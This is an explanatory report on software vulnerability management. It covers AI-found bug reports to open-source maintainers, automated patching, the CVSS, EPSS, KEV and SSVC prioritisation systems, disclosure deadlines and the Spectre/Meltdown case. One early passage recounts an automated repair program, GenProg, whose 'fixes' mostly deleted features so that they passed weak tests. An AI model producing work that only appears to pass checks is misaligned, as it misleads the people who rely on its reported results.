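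Maintainers' workload depends on more than the number of reports. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are always too long, however simple the problem, and that people still write better ones. He also points out that users normally report problems they have run into, while AI tools find problems that no user has ever had. Many of those are unlikely to matter in practice, but a maintainer has to read the report to find out.

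Curl's team has responded by classing more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so that it does not have to publish formal advisories for them. Since late October it has also handled reports of less severe flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg says the project may leave Anthropic's scheme if the findings remain this trivial. Declining a free and mostly accurate scan can be sensible for a project with limited time.

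Money could ease the shortage if it paid for people's time. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but the money is in credits for using its models, according to TNW (2026). The credits will help maintainers only if the models can take over some of the reading and repairing.

### Can machines write the patches?

Early attempts at automatic repair were much less successful than they first appeared. GenProg, a research program, changed faulty code in many small ways until a version passed the project's tests. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. In 2015 Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches and found that they correctly fixed only two bugs. Most of the other patches amounted to deleting a feature, and they passed because the tests did not check that the feature still worked.

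Newer systems do much better. In August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 43, leaving about a third of the planted flaws unpatched. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The contest was a more demanding test than GenProg's because the organisers knew what a correct repair of each planted flaw had to do.

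Results from ordinary projects are less encouraging. Stenberg wrote in May that AI tools can often suggest a patch, but that the patch is usually not a complete fix. In the November batch, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a developer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

Automatic patches may therefore save less time than expected. Suppose the team that receives 50 flaws a week and fixes 40 spends an hour on each fix, with 45 minutes to understand the problem and 15 to write the patch. A tool that wrote perfect patches would save only the 15 minutes, letting the team fix about 53 flaws a week, just enough to keep up. If the patches needed correcting and saved only half the writing time, the team would fix about 46 and its backlog would still grow.

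Anthropic's scanner requires a person to approve each patch before it goes into the code, although skipping that review would save the most time. The one completely wrong report in curl's November batch supports that rule. It recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

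## How do security teams decide which flaws to fix first?

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so a security team that can predict which ones they will use can leave much of its backlog unfixed.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck divided this count by the number of CVE records published in those months to estimate that attackers use 1.4% of flaws. Many of the 495 flaws were published earlier, so 1.4% is not the share of that period's new flaws that were attacked. The company gathers its evidence from security firms, government agencies and its own decoy computers.

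Root Evidence (2026), a security start-up, grouped flaws by publication date instead. It found confirmed attacks on 3,769 of the 253,912 flaws published between January 2018 and July 2026, or 1.48%. The two estimates agree partly because Root Evidence took its attack data from VulnCheck's list and a US government list.

Network sensors give a higher figure. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) combined data from four organisations whose sensors compare internet traffic with the signatures of known attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. Sensors count an attempt even if the target was not vulnerable, which may explain much of the gap.

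Both methods miss attacks, because a sensor cannot recognise an attack that has no signature and a list depends on somebody reporting what happened. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but the government list included only 12 of those.

Even among the flaws attackers use, most affect few organisations. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of them never turned up in more than 0.02% of organisations. Old flaws remain a risk, since 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago.

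The surge in published flaws has not yet brought a similar rise in attacks. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which Garrity considers in line with 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used 14 (1.3%). Many attacks come later, so these figures may rise. If they do not, choosing which flaws to fix first will still get harder, because any ranking method produces more false alarms as the flaws worth fixing become a smaller share of the total.

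### CVSS: how bad would an attack be?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or more is "high", and 9.0 or more is "critical". An analyst answers set questions about how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires a login or a mistake by a user. Further questions cover the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. Version 3.1 turns each answer into a number. In the simplest case, where the damage stays within the vulnerable component:

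exploitability = 8.22 × route × difficulty × login needed × user action needed

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If anyone on the internet can easily attack a program without a login or a user's help, the four exploitability values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives an exploitability of 3.89. If the attacker gains complete control, C, I and A are each 0.56, the impact is 5.87 and the score is 9.8. The first exploitability value drops to 0.55, and the score to 8.4, if the attacker must already have access to the machine.

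This calculation does not account for how likely an attack is, so the score stays the same when someone publishes working attack code. CVSS has optional measures for current threats and for the importance of the affected system, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that only the basic score circulates widely. About half of all published flaws score 7 or more, so a "high" score does little to narrow the choice.

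### EPSS: how likely is an attack?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to use a flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes the scores daily. A machine-learning model produces them from past attacks and details of each flaw, including the software's supplier, the flaw's age, published attack code and the CVSS answers. The version Jacobs and colleagues describe used 1,477 inputs.

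*EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that builds the EPSS model, announced a fifth version in June 2026 covering more than 318,000 flaws. The company measured how well the new and old versions rank attacked flaws above others, with 1 as a perfect score. On the same data, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514.

EPSS has three practical weaknesses. It can score only flaws with a public record, so it cannot help a maintainer rank the reports that Anthropic sends privately. It also does not account for how much damage an attack would do or how a particular company has set up its systems.

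The third weakness is that low scores add up. If a company has 200 flaws, and each has an independent 1% chance of being attacked somewhere in a given month, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The attackers may target other companies, but this company still cannot treat all 200 flaws as safe.

### Comparing two rules by coverage and efficiency

Researchers judge a ranking rule by two measures, which *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) defines as follows:

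coverage = attacked flaws that the rule selects / all attacked flaws

efficiency = attacked flaws that the rule selects / all flaws that the rule selects

Coverage is the same quantity as a medical test's sensitivity, and efficiency is the same as the test's positive predictive value. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that a team would fix by following the rule.

Jacobs and colleagues compared fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more with fixing every flaw with an EPSS score of 0.088 or more. The first rule required fixing 58.1% of flaws and the second 7.3%, and both covered about 82% of the attacked ones. The table applies those figures to 10,000 flaws and assumes that 400 come under attack in the next 30 days:

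| | CVSS 7 or more | EPSS 0.088 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to fix | 5,810 | 730 |
| Attacked flaws fixed | 328 | 328 |
| Attacked flaws missed | 72 | 72 |
| Flaws fixed but not attacked | 5,482 | 402 |
| Coverage | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 6% | 45% |

The published figures for the next version of EPSS imply an attack rate close to the assumed 4%. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports an efficiency of 6% for the CVSS rule and 47% for an EPSS rule with roughly the same coverage.

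A team with a fixed amount of time can fix more of the attacked flaws by choosing them with EPSS instead of CVSS. According to Cyentia, a team that fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more fixes 37% of the attacked flaws, while a team that fixes the same number chosen by EPSS fixes 93%.

These results come from people who helped build EPSS, and independent tests are less favourable. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a test on 28,377 flaws in which the 0.088 threshold caught only 48.9% of the attacked ones. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) studied flaws that were later added to the US government's list of attacked flaws, and found that fewer than 20% had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before they were listed.

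Both sets of findings can be right. Many flaws that come under attack in a given month were also under attack the month before, and the model can predict those easily. Koscinski and colleagues looked at the harder task of early warning. Their 50% cutoff is also much stricter than 0.088, so some of the flaws they counted as failures would still have been on the repair list of a team using the lower cutoff.

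Government lists are also an imperfect standard. *Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares CVSS and EPSS for teams with a fixed budget, cautions that someone may have attacked a flaw even if it is not on the US list.

Teams also need to check their thresholds regularly. The 0.088 cutoff was for EPSS version 3, and Empirical Security's *EPSS* reports that the same threshold creates a different amount of work in version 4. Where patches install automatically, a team may not need a threshold at all, because an unnecessary patch takes almost no work.

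### KEV: has someone already attacked?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since November 2021. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of attacks and users can take a clear step in response, such as installing a patch. The catalogue came with an order to federal civilian agencies, which generally had two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws on the list. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

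A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but it comes only after someone has used the flaw in an attack. CISA's catalogue is also incomplete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes VulnCheck's version, which adds others to CISA's entries for a total of 4,599 flaws.

Organisations are slow to fix even the relatively few flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, called known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of their KEVs in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

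### SSVC: what should the team do?

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives security teams an action to take, whereas a score leaves them to decide what to do. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it after its staff criticised CVSS in 2018. The team answers a few questions about a flaw, and a decision tree uses the answers to select an action. CISA's general version ends in one of four labels. Track means repairing the flaw on the usual schedule, and Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend calls for a faster repair and the attention of supervisors, and Act means repairing the flaw as soon as possible and informing the leadership.

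On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its 2021 order with one based on this method. CISA (2026) requires agencies to consider whether a system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the deadline for each combination:

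| Public system? | Attack can be automated? | Attacker's control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
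| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

The order explicitly allows agencies to postpone fixing some flaws. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadlines and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop. The people in charge agree on how to handle flaws before they see the results, as Wilson and Jungner wanted for medical screening.

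Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there is no record of compliance yet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

The method also depends on information that agencies may not have. VulnCheck found that CISA had supplied SSVC assessments for only 45.8% of CVE records, so agencies must judge the rest themselves. An agency that does not know which of its machines are publicly accessible can end up with the wrong deadline.

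Teams that use several scoring systems are likely to get conflicting advice. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system on 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found very little agreement, with only five flaws in the top 100 of all four. Some disagreement is inevitable because a severe flaw may be unlikely to attract attackers. CISA addresses this by considering both severity and attacks when it sets deadlines.

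### Reachability

CVSS and EPSS rate a flaw in general, but the flaw may be harmless in a particular program. Suppose an application uses a library to open PNG images, and the library has a flaw in its code for another image format. If the application never opens files in that format, the faulty code never runs. A scanner that only compares version numbers will still report the flaw.

Reachability analysis is meant to remove such findings. A tool starts at the points where the program begins or receives input, maps which functions call which others, and looks for a path to the faulty function. Stricter tools also check whether an attacker could control the data that arrives there.

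Checking whether a flaw affects the finished product can spare teams a lot of work. In 2018 Pashchenko and colleagues studied 200 popular Java libraries and found that about 20% of the components with known flaws were never part of the finished product, for instance because developers used them only for testing. The same year, Zapata, Kula and colleagues examined 60 JavaScript projects that still used library versions with severe flaws and found that as many as 73% were safe from them. The sample was small, so the 73% is only a rough guide.

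An unreachable flaw resembles an overdiagnosed cancer, but a developer can make the flaw reachable later by adding a feature that uses the faulty code. The tools can also miss a path to the flaw if the program chooses which code to load while running. Teams are therefore safer using reachability to postpone a repair than to cancel it, and repeating the analysis whenever the program changes.

### Why developers act on some findings and ignore others

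A correct ranking does not help if the person who receives the finding ignores it. Two large software companies found that whether people acted on a finding depended heavily on when it arrived and how often earlier findings had been wrong.

Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues describe Facebook's experience in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). Infer, the company's static analysis tool, looks for errors such as the use of missing data, which can make an app crash. At first Facebook ran it overnight on an app's entire code and gave developers a list of problems, almost none of which they fixed. The company then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its warnings as comments during code review, when colleagues check the change before it is added to the app. The fix rate rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate were the same.

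Distefano and colleagues give two reasons. A developer who is already working on the code does not have to stop another task and remember how the code works. The warning also goes to the right person automatically, whereas someone has to find an owner for each item on an overnight list.

Facebook did not randomly assign warnings to the two methods, and the warnings differed. The overnight list covered code already in use, where people might already have noticed an error that mattered. Part of the rise may therefore come from more useful warnings, but that alone is unlikely to explain a jump from almost nothing to 70%.

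*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), by Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, reports that in 2009 hundreds of the company's engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They thought 44% were worth a bug report, but the company fixed only 16%. In a later survey, developers considered 74% of the problems they saw while compiling their code to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared repository.

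Google later built Tricorder, which shows warnings from many analysis tools during code review. A tool can stay in Tricorder only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are "effective" false positives, meaning that a developer sees the warning and chooses not to act, even if it is technically correct. Developers can click "Not useful" on any warning, and if a tool collects too many of these clicks, its maintainers must fix or withdraw it. By 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

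Google's strict limit on false alarms means it misses some real problems. That is sensible for minor bugs, but a security team may accept many false alarms to catch one flaw that would expose customers' data. The team can have specialists check the warnings first, so developers see only the confirmed ones.

Like Facebook's overnight list, the AI-generated reports that open-source maintainers now receive concern old code and arrive while the maintainer is busy with something else. A low rate of false reports does not solve this on its own. Curl's November batch would barely meet Google's limit if the team fixed every genuine bug in it, but most of those bugs were trivial.

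### When nobody can install a patch

Security teams cannot always patch a flaw, because a patch may not exist or may be impossible to install. A factory may be unable to stop a production line for an update, and the maker of a hospital machine may have gone out of business or stopped supporting it. NIST's patching guide lists four broad choices for an organisation: reduce the risk, avoid it by removing the vulnerable software or equipment, transfer part of it (for example through insurance), or accept it. Measures that reduce the risk but leave the flaw in place are called compensating controls.

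The Symbiq infusion pump, which hospitals used to deliver drugs into patients' veins, shows what these controls involve. In July 2015 the FDA warned that an attacker on a hospital's network could take control of the pump and change the dose. Hospira, the manufacturer, had already stopped making it for other reasons. The FDA urged hospitals to replace it and, until then, to disconnect it from the network, close unused connections and monitor attempts to reach it.

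Disconnecting the pump from hospital networks created a different danger, because hospitals had used those networks to send each pump its list of drugs and safe doses. Staff now had to enter updates by hand, which the FDA said was laborious and prone to error. Neither the FDA nor Hospira knew of any attack on a pump in use. That is weak evidence that the controls worked, because attackers may never have tried.

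The US hosting company Rackspace is a better test because attackers did target it. In September 2022, Microsoft confirmed attacks on two flaws in Exchange, its email server, before it had a patch. Microsoft published a rule to block the web requests used in the attack, and revised the rule after researchers found ways round it. It released the patch on 8 November. Rackspace had applied the rule but postponed the patch because other users had reported that it caused login problems.

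On 2 December a ransomware group broke in through Exchange's webmail, a route the rule did not cover. About 30,000 customers lost their hosted email, and Rackspace closed the service for good. The company later said the attackers had opened the stored mail of 27 customers.

The rule had blocked one route to the flaw, while the patch would have closed the webmail route too. The rule was reasonable in September, when there was nothing better. By December Rackspace could have installed the patch, but it was still relying on the rule because it worried that the patch would cause login problems. That risk was real but much smaller than the eventual loss.

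General protections are less likely to fail in this way because they do not depend on knowing the attacker's route. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed activity logs, since these help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. Taking a machine off the public internet can also extend the deadline for fixing it under CISA's rules. If a flaw allows automated attacks and total control but is not in the KEV catalogue, the deadline goes from three days to 60. If the same kind of flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline stays at three days, because an attacker already inside the network can still reach the machine.

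When the remaining risk seems tolerable, or every alternative is worse, an organisation can formally accept it. A manager with authority over the system signs a record of the flaw, the reason for leaving it, the controls in place and the date of the next review. The review matters because the reason for leaving the flaw can change, as it would if the flaw was added to the KEV catalogue. A company with a large backlog and no such records is accepting the same kind of risk, but nobody has assessed it or agreed to take responsibility for it.

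## When is it safer to look for a flaw, or to reveal it?

Security teams can leave many known flaws alone because attackers use so few of them. This casts doubt on the value of searching for more. Publishing a flaw with its patch also alerts attackers to it, and many users install patches late or never. The security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that searching reduces harm only if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws, and if their secret attacks would have done more damage than the attacks that follow publication.

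### Rescorla's argument

Rescorla compares two ways a flaw can come to light. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the supplier, which publishes a warning and a patch together. Attackers read the warning and go after unpatched machines. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly until someone notices. The supplier then publishes the same warning and patch, and the same public attacks follow, so the only extra harm in the second case comes from the secret attacks.

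A researcher who has just found a flaw, and has no sign that anyone else knows of it, therefore faces this choice:

| | Nobody else finds it | An attacker finds it later |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal it | Public attacks | Public attacks |
| Keep quiet | No attacks | Secret attacks, then public attacks |

If p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw later, revealing it does less harm on average only when:

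p × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

Suppose public attacks would do users 100 units of harm and secret attacks 25. Revealing the flaw is then better only if p is above 80%. If most users' machines install patches automatically, public attacks might do only 10 units of harm, and revealing the flaw is better whenever p is above 29%.

Rescorla could not observe p, so he inferred it from how quickly people find flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become less frequent. If discoveries continue at a steady rate, the number must be very large, and two people will rarely find the same flaw.

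He used ICAT, the US government database that later became the National Vulnerability Database. For four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), he found no statistically reliable fall in discoveries as the systems aged. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

He then pooled all 1,391 flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even so, it would take roughly three years for half of them to come to light (the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). On that estimate somebody eventually finds every flaw, but Rescorla argued that secrecy could still be better because people would rather suffer a harm later than now. If future harm counts for 3% less with each year of delay, revealing a flaw today is better only if secret attacks would add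 at least 12% to the total harm. If the yearly discount is 12%, they would have to add at least 52%. He thought either figure unlikely, since attackers cannot use a flaw widely without someone noticing.

Rescorla called his data poor and did not claim to have proved that looking for flaws is useless. He suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster. His argument covers new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile, and that flaws already under attack needed a different analysis.

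### Does the stock of flaws shrink?

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's conclusion on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. ICAT often listed only the recent versions that a flaw affected, so it was a poor guide to the flaw's age. OpenBSD's developers publish every change to their code, so Ozment and Schechter could trace when each of 140 flaws entered the code.

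Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the seven and a half years studied, and 28 in the second half. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, one of which fitted the data acceptably. By that model's estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, and the expected time between reports had grown from about 20 days to 42. Progress was slow, since half of the old flaws found took at least 2.6 years to surface.

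The finding weakens Rescorla's argument but doesn't overturn it. If attackers would have found 67.6% of the flaws, revealing one is better only if secret attacks do at least about 1.5 times as much harm as public ones. Well-meaning researchers would have made many of those discoveries, so the real threshold is higher.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, points out that many flaws found before September 1999 never received the CVE number that ICAT required. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 came out in 1996, so some of their earliest discoveries may be missing, which would hide a decline. It is also possible that OpenBSD improved and the other systems did not.

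Later evidence supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 flaws and examined 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs became more secure with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code.

These studies count reported flaws, but none could measure how hard people were looking, so fewer reports may mean fewer flaws or fewer people searching. A new tool can also find flaws that earlier methods missed. Mozilla's 271 repairs to a single version of Firefox in 2026 suggest that the browser still held many such flaws.

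### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla's p also depends on rediscovery, which happens when two people find the same flaw independently. In a mailing-list exchange about his paper, one correspondent said that in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough.

Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that 14 (7.7%) of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder had at least two independent finders. This is probably an underestimate, because the records could include a second finder only if they reported the flaw before the patch came out. In one case, the second report arrived 15 months after the first, and Microsoft released the patch three months later.

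Two larger studies, published in 2017, were meant to inform governments that keep some flaws secret for spying. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits, pieces of attack code for flaws that had no public patch. The Intercept (2017) reports that the exploits came from one anonymous company, which had collected them over 14 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people discover and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average.

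These two figures do not fit together neatly. If exploits became public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public in the first year. The 5.7% also leaves out people who found the same flaw and kept quiet, who would worry a government most.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. The most famous example is Heartbleed, which had been in OpenSSL for years before Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

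| Study | Flaws examined | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | One company's secret exploits, 2002–2016 | 5.7% within a year |
| Herr and colleagues | All four products | 12.7% |
| | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| | Firefox | 14% |
| | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

Herr and colleagues first published higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20%. The team then found that Chrome's records marked some bugs as duplicates when Google's own testing system had generated both reports, or when one person had reported the bug twice. Removing these duplicates and rechecking the Firefox records lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

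The 2017 studies differ mainly because they sampled different flaws. Many researchers search popular browsers and phones for rewards, often with similar tools, so they tend to find the same flaws. The exploit company's staff probably preferred flaws that others would miss, since an exploit loses its value once the flaw is public. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report, so a finder who waits even a few weeks before reporting takes on much of the risk that someone else will find the same flaw.

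Even at the higher rediscovery rates, most flaws that a government keeps secret will stay unknown to others in the short term. But at a rate of 12.7%, a government that keeps 100 flaws secret should expect others to find about 13 of them, and it will not know which ones.

### What AI-assisted search does to the odds

More searching raises the rediscovery rate even if the searchers work independently. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and a researcher has found one at random. If everyone else finds 50 in the next year, the chance that they find this one is 5%. If AI tools let them find 300, it is 30%. People who run the same few models on the same popular programs are probably even more likely to find the same flaws.

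The evidence from 2026 fits this reasoning but is too limited to give a rate. Garrity counted 18 findings that were patched before Anthropic reported them. His count covers only ledger entries whose details were public. If those were mainly the 202 entries marked as fixed, the 18 make up about 9% of them. That share is similar to the older estimates, but it built up over months and omits flaws that others had found and not yet fixed. Some patches may also have removed a flaw by accident.

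Individual cases show more overlap. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, AISLE, another company that searches for flaws with AI, had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, independently flagged the code behind four of six flaws that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed. Companies are more likely to publicise matches like these, so the usual overlap could be much lower.

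A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for looking, because attackers are more likely to find the same flaws as defenders. It also makes delay more dangerous. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate flaws at the rate it was then reporting them. He expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and feared that attackers would find some too.

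### What a disclosure deadline is for

In the 1990s, some researchers grew tired of suppliers that were slow to fix reported flaws, and began publishing the details immediately on open mailing lists. Most researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately and publish after a set time. CERT/CC, which often mediates between researchers and suppliers, used a 45-day deadline. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used products, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014, and that became the usual convention.

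A deadline corrects a mismatch of incentives, because the supplier pays for rushing a patch, while its customers suffer if an attacker finds the flaw before a slow patch is ready. Ozment describes a model by Arora and colleagues in which suppliers without a deadline take longer to patch than is best for society. The same group found that immediate publication made suppliers patch sooner and more likely to patch at all, but led to more attacks. In another model, no single deadline suits every flaw, because the best length depends on how hard the repair is, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software.

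If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder normally publishes anyway. Users can then disconnect the program or block the route of attack, but attackers learn about the flaw too. The threat of publication works only if suppliers believe it, so finders sometimes have to publish even when waiting a little longer would be safer for users, though short extensions are a compromise.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets these times:

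| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Normal case | Publish after 90 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| The maintainer is close to a fix | Allow 14 more days on request |
| The maintainer has not replied after 30 days | Bring in an outside coordinator, and still publish at the deadline |
| Attackers are already using a critical flaw | Seek a patch or other protection within 7 days, with 7 more if needed |
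| A patch is out | Usually wait 45 days before publishing full technical details |

Garrity thinks the first and last rows contradict each other. They are compatible if Anthropic announces the flaw when the patch comes out and holds back the technical details for another 45 days, but the policy should make that explicit. He also found that Anthropic was not keeping to its schedule. In June, the details of ten findings were still secret after the 90-day limit, and another 168 findings were due to reach it within 30 days. Withholding details past the deadline may be safer for users in the short run, but maintainers will take the next deadline less seriously.

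#### Deadlines for overloaded maintainers

A deadline puts pressure on a supplier that could fix a flaw but would rather spend the money elsewhere. It does little to help volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in May to slow down, and the company's policy is to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings.

Suppose that Anthropic has found 100 flaws in one program, and its maintainers can fix five a week. If Anthropic reports them all at once, the maintainers will have fixed about 64 after 90 days, and Anthropic will publish the other 36 unpatched. If it reports five a week, it publishes none unpatched, but the maintainers do not hear about the last ones until the 20th week. The flaws are just as dangerous before Anthropic reports them, but the maintainers cannot yet warn anyone or look for signs of an attack.

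Pacing is still better if the finder sends the most dangerous flaws first. That depends on the finder's judgement of severity, and maintainers often disagree with Claude's ratings. The finder could improve on this by first giving maintainers a short list of everything found, then sending full reports at the agreed pace. Maintainers could then choose the order themselves, but more people would know about the unpatched flaws and a leak would do more damage.

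### Spectre and Meltdown

On 1 June 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm that their processors had the design flaws later known as Spectre and Meltdown. Software suppliers could reduce the danger, but nobody could remove the flaws from chips already in use.

Meltdown and Spectre both exploit the way processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. A malicious program can work out what that data was by measuring how long different reads take. Meltdown let a program read memory that belonged to the operating system, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre tricks another program into exposing its own secrets, and affects nearly all modern processors.

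#### Seven months of secrecy

Horn's employer normally published flaws after 90 days, but the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 because suppliers of processors, operating systems, browsers and cloud services all had to prepare. The secret was hard to keep. Two other teams found Meltdown independently, probably because they were following the same published research on cache timing. Linux developers also had to write part of their protection in public, and outsiders noticed how urgently they were working. The Register reported the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

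The secrecy gave the largest suppliers time to prepare but left others with none. OpenBSD's developers and many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, which also learned of them that way. If Intel and the others had warned more companies, more machines would have been protected on the first day, but the risk of an earlier leak would have been greater.

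#### Partial protection

CERT/CC's first advice was to replace the processor. Since there were no unaffected equivalents to buy, it soon recommended installing updates instead. Suppliers used different measures for each flaw:

| Flaw | Main protection | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | Operating systems hide their memory from ordinary programs | The attack no longer works, but affected machines run slower |
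| Spectre, variant 1 | Programmers add barriers at risky points in their code, and browsers keep websites apart | No general fix, so each program needs its own repairs |
| Spectre, variant 2 | Updates to the processor's internal instructions, and a safer way of building programs | Researchers later found ways round it on some chips |

How much the fixes slowed a computer depended on what it was doing. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, estimated early in 2018 that busy databases would run 8 to 19% slower and programs that mostly calculate 2 to 5% slower. Some early fixes caused new faults. Intel told customers on 22 January to stop installing its first update because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

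Intel began selling processors with built-in protection against Meltdown in late 2018 and added protection against variant 2 to its server chips in 2019. Variant 1 still needs software repairs. Companies keep servers for years, so many went on running old chips with the slower protections. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that the main defence against variant 2 failed on several older Intel and AMD processors. The additional patches slowed the affected machines by between 14 and 39%.

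#### Was it right to reveal them?

By Rescorla's reasoning, the answer is probably yes. Several teams had found the flaws within months of one another, so an attacker was likely to find them too. Spectre was also a new kind of flaw, a category Rescorla had excluded from his argument, and it led researchers to related problems that chip designers could then avoid.

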